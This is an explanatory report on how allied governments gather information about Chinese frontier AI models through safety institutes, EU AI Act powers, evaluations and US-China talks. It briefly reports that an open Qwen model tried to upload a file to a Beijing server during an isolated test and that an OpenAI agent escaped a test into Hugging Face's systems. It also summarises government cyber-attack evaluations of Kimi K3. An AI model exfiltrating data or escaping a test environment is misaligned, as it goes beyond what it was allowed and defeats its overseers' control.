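# How Western and Allied Governments Learn About Chinese Frontier AI Progress

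## What do governments want to know about Chinese frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Other governments have to decide whether to buy these models and defend their networks against people who misuse them. The leading American developers let some allied governments test their models by agreement, but Chinese developers give those governments almost no such access. Officials in London, Berlin or Tokyo therefore have to work out what China can do from research papers, downloadable models, estimates of chips and data centres, secret intelligence, and whatever the US government and American companies share.

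### Open-weight and closed models

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The largest models have trillions of them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a range of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download.

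An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its training data and code usually stay secret. Chinese companies and newspapers tend to call such models "open source", though People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), explains that the term mostly means open weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. They send a prompt and get an answer, and the developer can log the exchange, change the model or cut the user off.

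A government that has downloaded the weights can test the model on its own machines for as long as it likes without telling the developer. Anyone else, including criminals, can do the same, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copies, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### The developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models. Knowing about four of them and one chipmaker is enough to follow most of the debate.

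DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou whose R1 model startled investors and many American commentators in January 2025. Its current model, V4.1-Flash, was released in September 2026 and has 552 billion parameters. Anyone may download it and use it commercially (Franzen 2026). DeepSeek (2026) describes it as the smallest model in a new family, with a V4.1-Pro still to come.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. It then published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on the combined index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, behind only the American developer Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A model can lose its place within months, as K3 did when it fell from third on the same company's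 ranking in July to ninth by mid-September (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models and has long released their weights in many sizes. On 16 November 2026 it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). A foreign government can therefore download and examine the smaller model, but can use Qwen4-Max only on Alibaba's terms.

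Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. GLM-5.4 appeared in its subscription service on 23 November, before any formal announcement. Huawei is relevant here mainly because it makes the Ascend chips that Chinese developers use in place of the American chips that export rules block.

### Safety institutes and their access

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both give models tasks with measurable outcomes, such as breaking into a mock company network. They also test a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests.

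UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before their public release, and it has measured American closed models with their safeguards switched off. It tested Kimi K3 only after launch, through a hosting setup that limited it to a selection of tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The British work with American developers is voluntary. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, credits it with helping to fix weaknesses before systems are widely used. A government that first sees a model on launch day is too late to help in this way.

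### Five questions

"How good is Chinese AI?" is too vague to guide a decision. It breaks down into five questions:

1. What can the models that Chinese developers have released do?
2. What can the models that they have not released do?
3. What chips, money and people stand behind the models?
4. What safety testing do the developers carry out?
5. What do the Chinese state and military intend?

Released models are the easiest to assess, though assessing them is harder than the published scores suggest. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, tests coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by themselves). In October Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November Alibaba published charts that, as Stan relays them, put Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 and Opus 5.5 at 59.6. Opus is slightly ahead in Moonshot's results but well behind in Alibaba's. The most likely explanation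 is that the companies ran the test differently, and a government with only their figures cannot tell which setup was fairer.

Governments need to know about Chinese frontier AI most urgently for cyber defence. UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test was much easier than breaking into a well-run bank. But the testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. National cyber agencies need findings like this to decide how hard to press small firms and local councils to fix their systems.

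Unreleased models are a different problem, because outsiders may have no access to a company's best model. K3.1 Pro is an unusually clear example. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, up from 33.3% for K3, while Constantin reports that a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. So Moonshot has built a more capable hacking model than the one it released, and the public knows about it only because Moonshot chose to mention it.

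Press reports seldom reveal much about what a forthcoming model will be able to do. For example, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (Lü, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the expected size of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5 (about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times the size of the current base model), and its expected release month, December 2026, but almost nothing about its capabilities.

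Governments have to decide how quickly to act. Suppose a government plans to replace old control software in its power grid over two years. Whether that is fast enough depends on which models attackers will be able to download next spring, and which ones the Chinese state might be able to use before then. UK AISI's estimate that the leading open models ran four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks helps a government judge what attackers will be able to download, but it doesn't cover models that developers keep to themselves.

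Chips, money and people bear most directly on export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to major makers of that equipment, must decide how closely to follow, at a cost to their own companies. They want to know whether the controls work, and the evidence is mixed. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, as Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times. His explanation suggests that the controls are working. But he also said that his team had responded by redesigning the whole system and had made it 55 times more efficient in two months, so the controls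 may also be pushing Chinese developers to learn to manage with less computing power.

The reasons for Moonshot's progress are even less clear. The White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and Beijing rejects the charge. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives much of the credit for K3 to talent, infrastructure and resources. Each explanation calls for a different policy. If the cause was smuggled chips, the remedy is better customs enforcement. If it was distillation, American companies need to guard their services more closely, and a tighter Dutch licence would achieve little. If it was good engineers with enough money, neither measure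 would do much. Money is plentiful, as DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

Governments deciding whether to use Chinese models need to know how those models were tested for safety. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has already built a language model for Southeast Asia on top of Qwen, and other public bodies face the same choice. Chatham House, in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), argues that Britain should not copy any American ban on Chinese open models, because the cost would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. That is a fair point about price, but a ministry would still want to know what the developer checked before release, and it mostly has to rely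 on the developer's word. Alibaba, for example, says that it removed data that would boost attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

Outside evidence is less reassuring. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to. In October the AI company Cohere, which sells competing models, said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. There is also some doubt about removing dangerous training data, a method on which both Moonshot and Alibaba rely. UK AISI found that it worked for open protein models, but that further training might undo the effect. It is unclear whether the same is true of hacking skills, which is an important question for models that anyone can retrain.

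The intentions of the Chinese state and military matter most to diplomats and are the hardest to establish. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised cooperation through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called for AI to remain under human control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. A foreign ministry deciding whether to join the new organisation or propose a joint commitment on human control has to judge how sincere these statements are. Chatham House sees the organisation as a counterweight to American influence over global norms. Beijing could also be worried about losing control of AI, and governments cannot tell from speeches which motive is stronger. The speeches also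 contain almost nothing about how the Chinese military uses AI models.

### Where the answers come from

Governments learn about Chinese frontier AI from seven kinds of source. In the table below, a "direct channel" is a standing arrangement through which a Chinese developer or official body gives a government information or model access.

| Source | What it consists of | What it can help answer |
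|---|---|---|
| Direct channels | Talks, information-sharing or test access agreed with the Chinese side | Unreleased models; safety testing; state intentions |
| Papers and filings | Technical reports, stock-exchange documents | Chips, money and people; safety testing; the design of released models |
| Model testing | A government's own tests of a model it has downloaded or rented | Released models; whether their safeguards hold |
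| US assessments | Evaluations by CAISI and other findings from Washington | Released models; chips and money |
| Chips and data centres | Estimates of chip supply, buildings and electricity use | Chips; a rough limit on what unreleased models could be |
| Intelligence | Secret collection by a country's own agencies or its allies' | Unreleased models; chips, money and people; state and military intentions |
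| American companies | Signs of distillation in their own traffic, studies of rival models | How developers trained their models; released models |

Governments have the most sources on released models and can check one source against another. Only direct channels and intelligence provide information about the Chinese state's intentions. They are also the only sources that could reveal what an unreleased model can do, since a count of chips gives at best an upper limit. A country without a large intelligence service has to get this information from an ally, usually the United States, or persuade somebody in China to talk to it.

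## Do safety institutes and regulators outside the US have direct access to Chinese developers?

As of December 2026, safety institutes and regulators outside the United States have some contact with Chinese safety researchers, but Chinese developers give them little of the access that American developers do. Since August, the European Union has been able to demand documents and model access from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in its market, including Chinese companies. Public information may not show all the access that exists, because an institute could have a confidential arrangement with a Chinese developer.

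### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

A foreign safety institute looking for its Chinese opposite number would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. The summit's list of side events called it the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project. CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

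- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology)

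DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. A foreign institute could sign an agreement with CnAISDA and still have no right to see these companies' models.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. They saw few signs that it would test models at home, as UK AISI and CAISI do.

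Some of its members do run tests. Between them, CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have checked models for risks ranging from output that harms China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so an official who hears that a Chinese model passed a safety evaluation has to ask whether the testers were looking for weapons advice, material that embarrasses Beijing, or both.

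For a foreign government, the main attraction of CnAISDA is its people. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science), Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not determine the exact relationship, so a visitor may be talking to influential people without knowing whether they speak for the state.

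CnAISDA has kept up its foreign contacts since that study. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as a chance for CnAISDA to engage foreign counterparts. At the 2026 conference, on 18 July, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening meeting for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. These details come from *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published by one of the hosts, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The account mentions no agreement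 to share models or test results.

UK AISI tested Kimi K3 only after Moonshot released it that same month, which suggests that Moonshot had not given the institute early access. There is less evidence about the other institutes. People from Singapore and South Korea attended the Shanghai meeting, but they may not have come from their countries' safety institutes, and attending a meeting gives far less access than testing a model. The host reported that other countries took part but did not name Japan, Canada, Australia or France. None of this rules out a private arrangement between one of these institutes and a Chinese developer.

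### China and the International Network

Government safety institutes compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in December 2025 as at the founding in November 2024, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In December 2025 the network also adopted this name, and Britain took over as its coordinator.

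Nobody has fully explained China's absence from the international network of AI safety institutes. China attended the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and signed a declaration supporting an "internationally inclusive" research network. It also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but was not among the countries that agreed to build a network of institutes. When the founding members met in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a formal member.

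DigiChina lists the explanations observers gave in private for China's absence. Chinese officials may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The first explanation is now weaker, because China has had a self-declared counterpart since February 2025 and was still not a member ten months later.

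Supporters of admission can point to the Network's focus on measurement. If Chinese and Western testers ran the same tests in the same way, governments could compare the results directly, without guessing why two companies report different scores for the same model. Yao made a similar argument in Shanghai, saying that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests. Singer and colleagues add that working with CnAISDA offers insight into how China's approach to frontier AI is changing. Membership might also strengthen the position of Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic risks, in a system whose leaders put economic growth first.

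Opponents of Chinese participation in the Network also have serious arguments. DigiChina expected resistance to continue as competition sharpened after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Some test methods are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network is partly a guide to making it do so. CCID, one of CnAISDA's eight members, has an arm that works with the military industry, which would make some governments reluctant to share such methods. Those governments might also get little in return, because CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. If so, a seat in the Network would give Beijing that part whether or not it shared any information.

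Admitting China to the Network matters less than either side implies for a government that wants to know what Chinese models can do. The UK government describes the Network as a group that exchanges knowledge about measurement. Britain tests American models because the developers have agreed to it, not because both countries belong to the Network. If China were admitted, governments would mostly learn how Chinese testers work. They could learn much of that without full Chinese membership, through a joint exercise on a less sensitive subject such as how models perform in different languages.

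### What Chinese companies have promised

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks, define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also promised to be open about how they do this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

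The text says that companies should share more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. That would be the US government for OpenAI and the Chinese government for Zhipu. The text allows Zhipu to brief UK AISI but doesn't require it to.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body close to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose more about their safety practices. These commitments are also voluntary and give foreign governments no right to ask for anything. A ministry considering a Chinese model can still use both texts to decide what to ask the developer, starting with questions about the framework that Zhipu promised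 to publish.

### What the EU can demand

The EU can rely on its AI Act of 2024, which covers foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines this as making the model available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

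| Type of model | Technical documents for the AI Office | EU representative | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Risk tests, incident reports and cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without systemic risk | Exempt | Exempt | Required | Not required |
| Closed, without systemic risk | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Open or closed, with systemic risk | Required | Required | Required | Required |

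The technical documents are the most useful part for a government trying to understand Chinese progress. They cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Under Article 53 of the Act, the exemption for open models applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max would not qualify because it is closed.

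Whether a Chinese open model has systemic risk often comes down to arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The extra training that produced R1 was far smaller, so R1 too would have escaped the automatic presumption.

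Newer models may cross the threshold. One that used 100 billion parameters per token would do so after training on about 17 trillion tokens. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters in total, but models of this size usually activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the total is not enough to show whether it crossed the threshold.

The AI Office would normally find the compute figure in the technical documents, but the developer of an open model has to supply those only if the model has systemic risk, which usually depends on the compute figure. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. If the developer doesn't come forward, the AI Office can start from outside estimates, or use Article 91, which allows the Commission to request any further information it needs to check compliance.

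Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the AI Office to request the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The AI Office can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Anyone can already download the weights of an open model, so for those models the AI Office would gain the code and information about training. For a closed Chinese model, the rules would give it far more access than any outside customer gets.

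### What limits the EU's powers

The rules for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's powers therefore came too late to explain the surprise of early 2025.

It is also unclear how far the powers extend to unreleased models. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and concludes that a developer's duties at that stage are open to interpretation. The Commission, however, expects developers to notify it while a model with systemic risk is still in development. For example, a cyber agency would most like to test the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained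 on unfiltered data, but if Moonshot never offers that version in Europe, the company's lawyers could argue that the AI Office has no right to see it.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. None of the main Chinese developers was on the list in September 2026. TechInformed reported that the first published list had no Chinese companies.

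A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and Meta hasn't signed either. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that non-signatories can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. But the AI Office finds it easiest to build a working relationship with signatories. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice, and reserves formal powers for when those discussions fall short.

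The same pattern appears in a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) counted about 190 signatories in August. It named the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese one, so no Chinese model developer had signed. The article suggests that developers seeking approval in Europe could run into Chinese limits on sending frontier model weights abroad. Those limits would matter most for closed models, whose weights have not left the company.

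### The first requests

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

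Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the AI companies that received the EU's information requests. A Commission spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). "Asia" could mean China, but it could also mean Japan or South Korea.

Some Chinese developers may have been on the list. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Chinese developers outside the code could fit either description, but this is a guess about whom the Commission contacted.

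The publicly known follow-up concerns American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office also has to choose its targets carefully, because the unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A study that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

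If a Chinese developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Alibaba has a lot to lose because it sells cloud services in Europe, and the German engineering group Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software. The Commission has already opened proceedings against AliExpress, Alibaba's shopping site, under another EU law.

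A startup that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe has less reason to cooperate. The EU could order European hosting companies to stop offering the startup's model, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Office may also get information without the developer's help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations. European companies that build products on a Chinese model have their own complaints channel, and they may well notice if documents are missing or wrong.

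### The data protection cases against DeepSeek

DeepSeek responded differently to foreign regulators in two cases in 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why it needed them, whether it stored them in China and what kind of information it had used to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority learned almost nothing from this reply, which it found wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

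South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got much further. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country and admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the regulator investigated. The regulator reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the service to improve security and the user experience, and had stopped sending the prompts. Downloads resumed at the end of April.

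The Korean case shows that a foreign regulator can get specific, checkable answers from a leading Chinese developer, at least when the company wants to keep its app in the country. But the answers were about who received users' data and on what legal basis. Neither authority tried to find out how well DeepSeek's models could write code, attack a network or help someone make a weapon, because data protection law does not cover those questions.

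## What can official talks with Beijing reveal?

American and British officials have held several rounds of talks with Beijing about AI since 2024, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Officials can learn from such talks how Beijing approaches AI policy. They seem to learn much less about Chinese models, since none of the published accounts mentions China sharing test results or technical details.

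### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A White House director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to statements from the two governments, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

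Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement contains no information about either country's AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, an analysis of the planned US-China talks written after June 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks without any institution that understood or had authority over frontier models. Staffing is probably only part of the explanation, since the new administration could have kept the channel and sent better-qualified people.

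### Britain and other allies

Britain and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The co-chairs were Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, and Chris Jones, who ran international science and technology at the British Foreign Office. China also sent officials from its planning, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Britain sent people from its technology and trade departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy.

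*China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two sides exchanged views on opportunities, challenges and each country's policies. They also agreed to keep in touch about global AI governance and to help developing countries build their skills. Britain had published no account of its own when the consultancy Concordia AI covered the meeting soon afterwards in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia AI thought the British might have raised the risks of frontier models but could not confirm it.

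Foreign ministers Yvette Cooper and Wang Yi met in Beijing in June 2026 for the eleventh UK-China Strategic Dialogue, which covers the whole relationship. AI was a small part of the talks. According to the Chinese statement, as summarised in MLex's *China, UK highlight cooperation in trade, AI at Beijing dialogue* (2026), Cooper named AI as one of five areas for closer cooperation, along with trade, finance, energy and climate change. Wang asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly and to define its security limits "reasonably".

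The EU also discussed AI with Beijing at a digital dialogue in September 2023, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in May 2024.

### The Trump-Xi agreements of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Beijing announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society notes that Washington had issued no matching statement.

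On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, mentions AI in a single sentence, without detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the pre-summit meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

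The signals from the Washington summit were confusing. On 24 September, Trump said that he expected no move towards AI guardrails and that China also wanted to leave things as they were, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Then, late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel.

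The White House calls the U.S.-China talks on AI the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the talks aren't limited to systems smarter than people. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. Under both, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold their next exchange in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and set up a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

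Beijing then disclosed little about the dialogue. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking through it, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. On 8 October a journalist asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Either another department was running the dialogue or the ministry didn't want to discuss it.

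### Did the two sides exchange testing practices?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he linked this to the dialogue, which the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was due to advance. This was the most promising agenda item for allied governments because it was the closest any of these talks had come to the models themselves.

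It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three public accounts of the meeting leave it out:

- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication about safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.
- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
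- Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Officials may have compared testing methods in private, met later in November, or postponed the discussion. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

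Allied diplomats can learn from comparing the American and Chinese accounts. Bessent called the military commitment a major achievement of the trip, but Xinhua's report doesn't mention it. Xi may have accepted it in private, or Bessent may have read a precise promise into a general remark about human control. Xi had used almost the same words at the Shanghai AI conference in July, so at least his public statement was not a new concession.

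In a serious exchange about testing practices, American officials could learn which dangerous skills Chinese testers look for and when they test for them. That would help show what safety work goes into Chinese models, but it would not reveal how a particular model had scored. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects cooperation to start with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

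The Americans also have to hold back some of their own methods. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for advanced cyber skills, partly because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. Chinese officials have little reason to describe their most sensitive tests if the Americans cannot describe theirs.

### What the incident channel leaves open

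Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or how either side should respond to an alert. None of the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gives these details.

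The threshold for reporting incidents matters most for learning about Chinese models. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If the two governments had to report cases like this, the channel could regularly provide information about how unreleased models misbehave. If they had to report only incidents that threatened the other country, the channel might carry no reports for years.

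China would also have a reason to keep quiet. If Beijing warned Washington that a model had broken out of a Chinese laboratory's test network, American analysts would learn that the laboratory had a model able to do it, perhaps months before release. An American warning would give Beijing the same kind of information. Each government has to weigh the danger of an accident against what the warning would reveal.

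Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, is more worried about misunderstanding. Without shared criteria for an alert and agreement on how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller system later. That seems realistic because the governments could appoint contacts before agreeing on every definition.

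### Would allies receive the warnings?

The channel is between Washington and Beijing. Neither government mentioned allies in its announcement, and public descriptions of the channel do not specify whether the United States may share a warning with them.

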